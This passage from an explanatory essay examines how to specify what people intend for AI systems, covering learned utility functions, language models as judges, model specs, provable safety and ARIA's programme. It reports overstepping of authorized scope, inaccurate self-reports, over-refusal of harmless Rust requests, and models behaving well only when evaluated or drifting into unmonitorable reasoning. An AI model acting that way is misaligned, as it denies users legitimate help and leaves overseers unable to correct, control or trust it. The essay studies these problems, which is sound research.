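1. Fix the value of M. By mediation, the two spoonfuls are now independent, so neither gives any information about the other.
2. By redundancy, the top spoonful reveals the kind of drink, and so does the bottom one. The two results always agree.
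3. If two independent quantities always agree, neither of them can vary.
4. So for any given value of M, only one kind of drink is possible.

Some rule therefore translates the robot's variable into Alice's. If M also meets the redundancy condition, a second rule translates in the other direction. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of this result for conditions that hold only approximately, which matters because few real concepts would meet them exactly.

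The result helps with the problem that Putnam's permutation raised, because both minds' variables are tied to the same spoonfuls, so a correct translation cannot swap coffee and tea. The result also suggests that a direct translator may exist for many ordinary concepts, even if the predictor's internal workings look nothing like a person's.

People would still have to judge whether the conditions hold. If some of the drinks contain sugar, the kind of drink no longer meets the mediation condition, because a sweet spoonful from the top still makes a sweet one from the bottom more likely. The two minds must also make the same predictions, but the vault is dangerous because the AI can predict things that people cannot. Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't show where it is in a network or guarantee that training will find it.

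Some of what people care about may not be a natural latent at all. For example, you can't tell from a spoonful of coffee whether it belongs to Alice. Other concepts, such as "easy to understand", depend on the minds of the people who use them. An AI might need such concepts to predict people but have no use for them in its own reasoning. Even when a concept is a natural latent, somebody has to decide that it is the one they meant. "Hot drink" might be just as natural as "coffee", and a robot that maximized the first could bring Alice tea.

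### Whether learning makes the gap worse

Learning a utility function is clearly worse than writing a formula for anyone who needs to know what the function rewards. A stranger who reads "liquid above 60 °C" in the coffee formula might realise within a minute that hot dishwater also qualifies. The stranger can't check a network this way until somebody has decoded it. So far, investigators have often failed to find even a single behaviour that researchers had planted in a network and could describe in one sentence.

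A learned utility function can be closer to what people want than a hand-written formula, even if it depends on more judgments. Suppose that each of the four judgments about the trained network has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all four are right is then about 66 percent. A formula that needs only two such judgments has an 81 percent chance, so it is the better choice. But if people find the goal hard to put into words, the chance that the formula covers the outcomes its designer didn't foresee might be only 10 percent. The chance that both judgments about the formula are right would then be 9 percent, compared with 66 percent for the trained network.

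Somebody has to judge whether a utility function is adequate however they obtained it, so learning also doesn't create the need for non-formal reasoning. Learning changes when people make these judgments and how easily others can check them. With a hand-written formula, people make the judgments when they choose the terms, which a critic can examine one by one. With a learned function, some of the judgments go into the data and the assumptions about how people choose, and a critic can examine these too. The rest are about what the network learned from the data, which people can't yet check reliably.

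A designer whose robot only presses a button on a coffee machine would therefore gain little from training a network and would lose a formula that anyone can read. If the robot has to look after Alice in her old age, the designer probably cannot write an adequate formula, so the disadvantages of learning are not a reason to write one by hand.

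## Relying on the system's own understanding of intent

Language models have learned a great deal about what people want, and we can use that knowledge without decoding their internal calculations by asking them questions in English. If we describe the mug of hot dishwater to a current model and ask whether it would satisfy someone who wanted coffee, the model will almost certainly answer no. So even if people can't avoid non-formal reasoning, they may be able to leave most of it to the model.

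### A model in place of a formula

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) made this case in detail. Early writing on AI risk often described machines that follow a badly chosen goal to the letter. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. In a 2017 talk, the researcher Nate Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room.

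Barnett argues that such stories raise two separate problems. People have to specify a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and they have to get an AI to pursue it. He thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had brought the first problem close to a solution:

1. Anyone who wants a utility function needs a way to get a value for any outcome. A machine that merely understands human values does not provide one, because it might lie or stay silent.
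2. GPT-4 largely does provide one. It gives sensible answers when people ask which outcomes are good, and it usually does what they mean even when their words say something else.
3. So people could soon use a model of this kind as the function, by describing an outcome to it and reading its verdict.

His standard was the judgment of an average human. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people or that it had solved the first problem completely.

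Fixing the model's weights, the wording of the question and the way the program picks an answer produces a formal function in the strict sense, because a computer can calculate it for any description. Whether it ranks outcomes as people intend is still a non-formal question, but people can check its verdicts one at a time in their own language. A model can also help think of cases, which was the hardest part of designing the coffee robot. The designer could ask it for a thousand outcomes that satisfy the formula but would annoy someone who wanted coffee, and the list would probably include dishwater.

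However, the model judges a description of an outcome. If the description mentions fresh coffee on the desk but not the laptop in pieces on the floor, nothing in it would lead the model to rate the outcome as bad. Somebody has to decide what to include. If the system that proposed the plan also writes the description, it may leave out what makes the plan bad, much as the camera in the diamond vault could show a reassuring picture.

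### Whether ordinary use fixes what "aligned" means

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, goes further and would let future superintelligent systems work out what "aligned" means. Negozio argues that ordinary use fixes the word's meaning, so nobody needs to define it, and that a rigid definition would only introduce loopholes. On this view, a system that has processed a vast record of human text, audio and video could infer the meaning more reliably than any individual.

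Relying on the system's own understanding works well for "coffee". People apply the word to the drink and not to dishwater, and a model trained on their texts learns the difference. "Aligned" is harder because people use it for several things, including obeying an instruction and doing what the user would endorse on reflection. Negozio suggests that a system should pass if it is aligned under any valid interpretation. Under that rule, a robot that keeps Alice supplied with cigarettes passes if obeying her requests is one valid interpretation. A stricter rule could require alignment under every valid interpretation, but no robot could meet it when Alice asks for a cigarette that she would refuse on reflection.

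A system might also understand the ordinary meaning but use another that suits it better. Negozio proposes having several very different systems check one another without being able to communicate, on the reasoning that they should be able to agree only on the true definition because there are infinitely many false ones. But some false definitions are much easier to arrive at than others. "Whatever human raters approve of" is close to the ordinary meaning and would fit most of the evidence, so several systems could adopt it independently. Kreisel similarly worried that the definitions of calculability might all have omitted the same thing.

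### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Yudkowsky and Soares replied to Barnett that they had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble understanding people. They thought the difficulty was getting it to act on what it understood. Yudkowsky compared better understanding to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might need but which give no reason to expect it to work. In his view, the complexity of human values still matters because a complicated goal is harder to instil in a system than a simple one.

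One argument for treating beliefs and goals separately is that feedback from the world corrects false beliefs much more than it corrects unwanted goals. A robot with false beliefs about heat will spoil the coffee, the soup and the bathwater, so training it on any of these tasks tends to improve its beliefs. A robot with an unwanted goal can do all three tasks well if that serves the goal. A system can therefore understand people very well without sharing their goals, as confidence tricksters often do with their victims.

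Critics answered that developers control the training signal and can penalize bad conduct just as they penalize false statements. This is true of conduct the developers can see, but the signal cannot distinguish a robot that wants to help Alice from one that wants the approval of whoever is watching, because both behave the same way while watched. Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might only be predicting what a moral person would say, but he found it simpler and more plausible that its good behaviour generalizes, as we would expect of a person who behaved that way. The possibility of a hidden goal does not refute him, because the dispute is about which goals training tends to produce.

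Barnett's argument could also make the second problem smaller, because developers might need to instil only a short instruction, such as "ask the model what is good and do that", instead of all of human values. One critic pointed out that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves anything. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and would know little about the situation, whereas a built-in model could follow every step of the system's reasoning. That is a real advantage, but the system would still have to act on the model's verdicts rather than look for descriptions that win approval.

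### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

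NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

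Such behaviour has at least two possible explanations. Suppose the coffee robot finds the kitchen locked and picks the lock. It may have judged that Alice wouldn't mind, and so misread her intent. Or it may have had the information that she would object, but picked the lock anyway because training had rewarded finished tasks. To find out which, we could show the same model a record of the episode, present it as the work of another robot, and ask whether Alice had authorized it. If the answer is no, the model can recognize the overstep, and the fault lies in how it chooses its actions.

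The reported findings fit both explanations. The model's inaccurate accounts of its own work fit the second slightly better, since a model that believed it had permission would have less reason to misreport what it did. But models also misreport things by mistake.

Some of the difficulty may come from instructions that do not specify what an agent is allowed to do. "Finish the report tonight" does not settle whether the agent may log in with a colleague's password. Most people would say it may not, but they would disagree about smaller liberties, such as opening a colleague's shared folder. Asking about every small liberty would make the agent nearly useless, but if it never asks, it will eventually do something its user would have forbidden. Developers have to decide how often it should ask.

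The case does count against assuming that conduct improves with ability. OpenAI had reported that the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable at complex tasks but worse at keeping to users' limits. If the model would have recognized its own oversteps when asked, then Barnett was right that people can get a usable judgment of intent from a model, and Yudkowsky was right that this judgment need not determine what the model does.

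### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Even a system that acts on the judge's verdicts may do badly, because its search for highly rated plans will also find plans that the judge rates highly by mistake.

For example, suppose a model that judges plans always recognizes an excellent one but wrongly rates one in every thousand ordinary plans as excellent. If a planner generates 10,000 plans and only one is excellent, the model will approve that one and about ten others. A planner that picks at random from the approved plans will pick an ordinary one about ten times in eleven, even though the model judges about 99.9 percent of the plans correctly.

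The automated judge of Lean translations probably became too lenient for the same reason when a translator had many attempts at each problem.

The judge's mistakes may also be systematic, because a model that learns from human ratings can learn the raters' regular errors. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the function will reward confidence, and a system that maximizes it will sound sure of everything. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses the argument that perfectly maximizing such ratings would be lethal. That conclusion depends on a very capable system pushing the ratings to an extreme. A model that only advises Alice on coffee machines could share the raters' bias and do little harm.

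Barnett anticipated the objection that human-level judgment is not good enough. He called a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay, in which Yudkowsky described the difficulty as capturing the judgments a person would make. Soares answered that the hard part was finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimizes for them, and had never been questions such as what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He did not think ordinary people could find such concepts directly either, though careful people might manage it indirectly by pointing the system at human reflection.

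Barnett asked for a prediction of something that people could do but upcoming models could not. Soares predicted that these models, if trained only on texts from 1990 or earlier, would not come up with ideas like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

They were partly describing different uses of a judge. When a model reviews the kinds of plans people make, such as a week's shopping, human-level judgment is roughly what we already rely on. But a system that searches every outcome it could bring about for the one with the highest score will find outcomes unlike any that humans have had to judge, so human-level performance on familiar cases is weak evidence that the judge will score these correctly.

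Abram Demski (2024), in *o1 is a bad idea*, takes a position between the two. He thinks language models "basically succeed" at bringing informal human concepts into a computer. If someone asks GPT-4 for a plan to eliminate cancer, it does not count killing every living thing as a success. But the boundaries of these concepts can be very unlike human ones. In adversarial examples, for instance, a network puts a picture in a different category after small changes that people would ignore. Demski concludes that the concepts are good enough for a lot of useful work, but that people should not simply optimize for them.

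He therefore worried about o1, an OpenAI model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever leads to better answers. He thought that with more training of this kind, people would again have to specify values exactly right.

### Whether intent needs a formula at all

Demski also describes an argument that leads people to look for a formula. According to this argument, human values are informal and people can get meaningful guarantees only about formal systems, so they must formalize human values to get guarantees. He thinks this would be extremely difficult because human values touch nearly every informal concept people have, so somebody would have to "finish philosophy" to complete the project.

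He attributed this reasoning, "in some sense", to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but agreed that his description was a caricature after a commenter quoted the institute's view that most effort should go into much more modest goals. One such goal is getting an AI to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level without causing anything weird or disruptive. This would avoid most of ethics, but "weird or disruptive" is also an informal phrase, and somebody would have to decide whether it covers a strawberry that smells of fish or a laboratory that uses half the city's electricity.

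Guarantees about narrower properties don't require a formula for human values. People can prove that a robot's arm never exceeds a certain speed, whatever the robot's owner wants. They give up a theorem that the robot does what its owner intends, but no theorem could have established that on its own.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a utility function is the wrong thing to look for. They reject four common assumptions: that people act roughly as if maximizing a utility function, that rational agents must maximize expected utility, that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

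Part of their argument is that preferences come from values and reasons, which a score leaves out. Suppose Alice takes half a cup because it would be greedy to finish the pot before her guests arrive. A utility function can record that she prefers the half cup, but not her reason, from which the robot could also have worked out what to do about the last slice of cake. A model that has learned how people use words like "greedy" may therefore have information that no list of Alice's choices contains.

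Another reason is that people may have no rate at which they exchange one value for another. Suppose the robot looks after Alice in her old age, and she values both independence and safety:

| Arrangement | Independence | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooks alone | 8 | 3 |
| Alice cooks while the robot watches | 5 | 6 |
| The robot cooks and Alice gives instructions | 4 | 5 |
| Alice cooks alone with a faulty stove | 7 | 2 |

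The robot can rule out the third arrangement because the second is better in both respects, and the fourth because the first is. Without an exchange rate between the two respects, it cannot rank the first against the second, but it can leave that choice to Alice. A designer who wanted a single utility function would have had to make up an exchange rate.

A traditional objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences will make foolish trades. The robot might move from the first arrangement to the second, since neither is better, and then from the second to the fourth for the same reason. Alice would end up with an arrangement worse in both respects than her original one. But the robot can avoid this by never accepting an arrangement worse than one it has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise hold that agents without a utility function can avoid exploitation.

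"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with norms suited to its role, such as the norms of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate these norms. Learned reward functions would still have a place in narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Designers would no longer have to give a number to every outcome, but someone would still have to judge what a good assistant would do and whether the written norms match what people agreed to.

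### Constitutions and model specs

AI companies already write down norms of this kind, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents are written in ordinary language and contain both broad principles and specific rules. During training, other language models often grade a model's responses against the document, so the results depend heavily on how those graders interpret it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms have a lot of discretion because they have to settle conflicts between principles.

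In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user who has to address a company's board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will save 50 percent.

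Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced it across most of them.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec, the only detailed public document of this kind at the time. Three judge models voted on whether each answer complied. The percentages come from samples of 1,000 scenarios each:

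| Scenarios | All five models complied | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

As disagreement among the five OpenAI models grew, it became more common for all five to fail, from 0.7 percent of scenarios where they disagreed least to 9.7 percent where they disagreed most. If the document were clear, we would expect at least one of five very different answers to be acceptable, so this suggests faults in the document. But some questions may be too hard for all five models, so Zhang and colleagues also read examples themselves.

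The Model Spec contains some direct conflicts. It asks models to assume that users have good intentions, and it also restricts dangerous information. If a user asks for something that could help either a researcher or a criminal, refusing breaks the first principle and answering breaks the second. A reader might decide that safety should come first here, but that would be the reader's own judgment, because the Model Spec doesn't list the risk in question.

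The document also had gaps. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. The judges found every answer compliant, though some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others suggested nothing. The document separated acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, but a utility function would also have to rank the acceptable ones.

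Where the documents leave a choice open, each company's models tend to make it in their own way. Claude models prioritized ethical responsibility, Gemini prioritized emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok prioritized efficiency. Users may never notice that someone, or a training process, has made this choice for them.

The models also made mistakes that had little to do with hard choices. One user asked for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language where "unsafe" is the name of a legitimate feature. Some of the larger models refused, while smaller ones identified the request as harmless. The larger models could probably interpret the word correctly, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training had made them refuse too broadly.

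All these scenarios were designed to be difficult, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday requests, and the models and the version of the Model Spec date from 2025 or earlier. A formula would have faced the same conflicts, and its designer would have had to settle each one in advance with a number, including those nobody had noticed. When two principles conflict in a document written in ordinary language, people can at least read both and rewrite one.

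### Grounds for trusting the judge

The stress test also measured how often models agree about what a text requires. Of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, o3 35.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent. Pairs of these models agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the responses, with an average of about 72 percent.

Chance could account for much of the judges' 72 percent agreement. They flagged about 40 percent of responses overall, and two judges who flagged that many at random would agree 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52). The real judges covered (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 42 percent, of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. This measure is Fleiss' kappa, and Zhang and colleagues report the same value, 0.42, which they describe as moderate.

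Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the principles, not carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge, o3, passed the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. People also disagree about whether an omission can be a falsehood, and Zhang and colleagues note that such readings are subjective for humans too.

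The choice of judge can therefore matter a great deal. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, the rate of universal failure is 9.7 percent under a majority vote and 49.4 percent if a single judge's objection is enough to flag an answer. Somebody has to choose between these rules, and if we ask another model to choose, we then need a reason to trust that model.

Agreement among judges would not be conclusive, since judges trained on similar texts may share mistakes. People also want to know how a judge reached its verdict. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Demski argues that when GPT-4 reasons step by step, the text shows, at least in a weak sense, how it arrived at the answer. Reinforcement learning can weaken this connection. If a strange phrase happens to improve a model's answers, training will reinforce it, and the model may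 gradually develop a private language.

Some readers of Demski's post thought that models that reason in text could be safer than the alternatives, as long as the text accurately reflects their reasoning. One of them pointed out that such text lets people notice when their attempt to give a model good values has failed, though it doesn't itself give the model those values.

Developers seem to be losing some of this evidence. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, based on evaluations, but that the model had become harder to monitor through its chain of thought. A model that has the intended goal could get the same scores as one that behaves well because it can tell when it is being evaluated, and a readable chain of thought is one of the few things that might distinguish them.

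People rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient trusts a pathologist partly because surgery and the later course of the disease have shown how often pathologists are right. Judges of intent can build a similar record on ordinary requests, because Alice can say whether the coffee was what she wanted. They can't yet build one on outcomes that nobody has experienced, or on changes to Alice that would also change her answer.

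## What assurance is possible

A proof alone cannot establish that a system will do what people intend, but people can still have better or worse grounds for trusting a system. Cryptographers have long been in this position. They prove theorems about the security of their systems, but attackers sometimes break those systems anyway.

### What a proof adds

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages in his new encryption system could also factor a large number n. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, describes two risks that this proof left open. Mathematicians believe that factoring is hard when n is large, but they haven't proved it. Ron Rivest also pointed out that an attacker could break the system far more easily by tricking the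 user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing.

To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. For example, let n be 77. The attacker picks 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23, and asks the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the user answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so the attacker has factored n and can read every message encrypted with it. An answer of 32 works too, and after an answer of 10 or 67 the attacker can try again with another number.

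Rabin's theorem is still true. It shows how anyone who can decrypt can also factor, and this attacker gets the user to do the decrypting. The formal definition of security didn't cover a user who decrypts whatever strangers send.

The proof itself can also be wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a proof of its security, and two years later other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof was only four pages long, but it contained a mistake that nobody had noticed.

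Muehlhauser concludes that nobody can be completely certain that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning based on it contains no errors. He thought friendliness would be much harder to define than security, because defining it takes a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at.

He also quotes a 2005 mailing list comment in which Yudkowsky explains what he hoped to gain from proofs about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky did not expect certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten.

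Non-formal arguments lack this property. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step argument has a 90 percent chance of being entirely right. With 100 steps the chance falls to 37 percent, and with ten thousand it is practically zero.

Yudkowsky's claim holds for proofs that a program has checked. A person who reads a proof of ten thousand steps could overlook a mistake at any of them. A checking program could have a fault too, but people can examine it once and then use it for proofs of any length.

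The comparison also slightly understates the reliability of non-formal reasoning, because careful people avoid relying on long chains of reasoning. A doctor may find three independent signs of the same disease. If each misleads her one time in ten, all three will mislead her together one time in a thousand. A designer who has to combine proof with judgment should therefore use proof for the long chains, keep the non-formal steps few, and find several kinds of support for each.

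### Guarantees that depend on a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that divide the work in roughly this way. Each approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what people are unsure about.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
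- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose we want a guarantee that the coffee robot won't scald Alice. The world model covers the motors in the robot's arm, the way liquid moves in a cup, and Alice's movements. The specification requires that no hot liquid touches her. The verifier might then prove that the chance of a scald is at most one in a million per cup.

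Because people are hard to predict, the model can include every movement Alice could physically make instead of predicting what she will do. The verifier then has to show that the robot is safe whichever movement she makes. The robot will be slower than one that correctly guessed she would stay in her chair, but the safety proof won't depend on a guess about her.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it. These are some of the steps on each scale:

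| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The general impressions of human judges | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | A formula for everything people might want in any context |
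| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search for failures that also examines the system's internal states | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The strongest specification would be a complete formula for human intent, but nobody knows how to write one. People will mostly work with the intermediate versions.

Any guarantee of this kind depends on the world model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. Then the system should meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99 percent over 100 steps but only about 37 percent over 10,000.

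A shorter period of use therefore gives a stronger guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or stop. They would monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong. They would also keep a trustworthy backup ready to take over, because just switching the system off can be dangerous, for example if it is driving a car.

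Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. They also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

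The argument about dangerous plans shows only that an AI system could have an accurate model. People need a model they can inspect, and a learned model may be far too complicated for that. Making assumptions explicit helps because critics can then challenge them one by one, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

### Proofs about physical machines

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had made a bolder claim in 2023. They argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable advanced AI. Their main idea relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. A powerful but untrusted AI could design a program and prove that it meets a specification. People would then need to trust only the specification and the proof checker, and the checker can be a few hundred lines of code.

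Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this method to hardware, because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the machines they run on. For example, a program that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip can change the bits stored in neighbouring rows. They propose starting with simple parts, such as sensors and memory, that provably meet their specifications, and combining them into larger systems. A sensor would provably detect tampering and erase its secret keys.

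Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for proving what will happen in the world. Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, circuits and structures. Like Melo and colleagues, he added that designers can choose systems that are easy to verify.

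Other people in the discussion doubted that complete laws would help. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen ice would not know how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on measurements of water itself and add generous safety margins for whatever their models leave out. This seems right, and it means the premises of a proof about a physical machine come partly from experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that even with perfect physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is poisonous without knowing what human cells are like.

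Another objection is that harm outside the machine is harder to rule out by proof. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. To prove that the program will never damage somebody's database by sending an innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown fault, we would need a model of every system it might contact, including faults that nobody has discovered. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA will never harm anyone would be harder still.

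Omohundro answered that he was mainly trying to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, not to prove that an advanced AI would always behave safely. A designer can state exactly what it means for a secret key never to leave a chip, and prove that the key will stay there against a specified class of attackers. One critic accepted this as a useful supplement but noted that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before that is in place to be the most dangerous.

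### What became of ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has backed this approach with £59 million. Dalrymple (2023) proposed in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might allow powerful AI to be beneficial without causing harm. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director. He later became its adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

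Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which check what the AI does against a specification.

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned an £18 million project to develop machine learning for such a system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably appear anyway. The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

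ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the earlier plan had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had since ruled this out. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

In August 2026, ARIA moved the whole research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA said in a note added to Dalrymple's document that the area's aims continue in full and that no active funding was affected. The programme is due to end in 2027. By November 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties, under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team will try to break each system.

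ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, so the change is not evidence that the method fails. But the programme moved towards software security, where specifications are relatively easy to write and formal proof already has a good record. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components in real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

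Ammann expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs. As this happens, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so part of the programme develops tools to help people examine them.

### An error budget

If a system with a proof of safety causes harm, at least one of four things must have happened: the system violated its specification, which the proof allowed with some small probability; the proof was faulty; the world model was wrong; or the specification permitted something harmful. The probability of harm is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these four failures, even if they are not independent.

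The following figures are invented:

| What could go wrong | Chance |
|---|---|
| The system violates the specification, within the limit that the proof allows | 1 in a billion |
| The proof or its checker is faulty | 1 in 100,000 |
| The world model is wrong | 1 in 1,000 |
| The specification permits something harmful | 1 in 50 |

The total is about 2.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the specification. Making the proof perfect and reducing the first two chances to zero would still leave the total at about 2.1 percent. Halving the chance of a bad specification would reduce the total to 1.1 percent.

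One in 50 may be too optimistic, given that more than a fifth of the theorem statements from a leading journal contained mistakes after expert review. But the sum is only an upper limit, because many faults in a specification never cause harm. A rule that omits earthquakes, for example, causes no harm in a year without one. However, a system that searches for high-scoring actions may find and exploit a fault, so its true risk could be close to the limit.

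Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar point in 2010 about scientific estimates of very small risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Scientists usually report only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

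Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react, and checking their arithmetic again would not have revealed the mistake.

The chance that a specification is wrong can't be calculated the way engineers calculate the strength of a beam. Putting a figure in the last row of the table is itself a non-formal judgment, and two reasonable people might differ by a factor of ten. The budget is still useful because they can see from it that their disagreement matters more than anything a better proof could settle.

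### Raising confidence in the formula

People who want to reduce the largest term can test the formula in several ways, whether it is a specification or a utility function.

The designer can state something she is sure should follow from the formula and try to prove it. For the coffee robot, she might expect that if the robot can bring coffee with a probability of 0.9, it will never bring plain water instead. A program that tries to prove this will fail and may return the more reliable kettle as a counterexample. She can discover the kettle problem this way without having imagined it, but she can't check expectations that never occur to her.

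Two teams can also write the formula independently and try to prove that their versions are equivalent. Two utility functions are equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. If the proof fails, the teams can ask Alice about an outcome or a gamble on which the two versions disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help find such cases.

Agreement between the teams should give less confidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each team has a 10 percent chance of making a serious mistake. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time, and even then their formulas would probably differ somewhere. But if half of each team's risk comes from something neither team would think of, there is a 5 percent chance that both formulas share a fault that comparing them will not reveal.

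Shared mistakes are common. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification and ran each resulting program on a million test cases. At least two programs failed in more than a thousand of these cases, far more than expected if failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Teams with different training, or one team that writes rules and another that collects examples, may share fewer mistakes.

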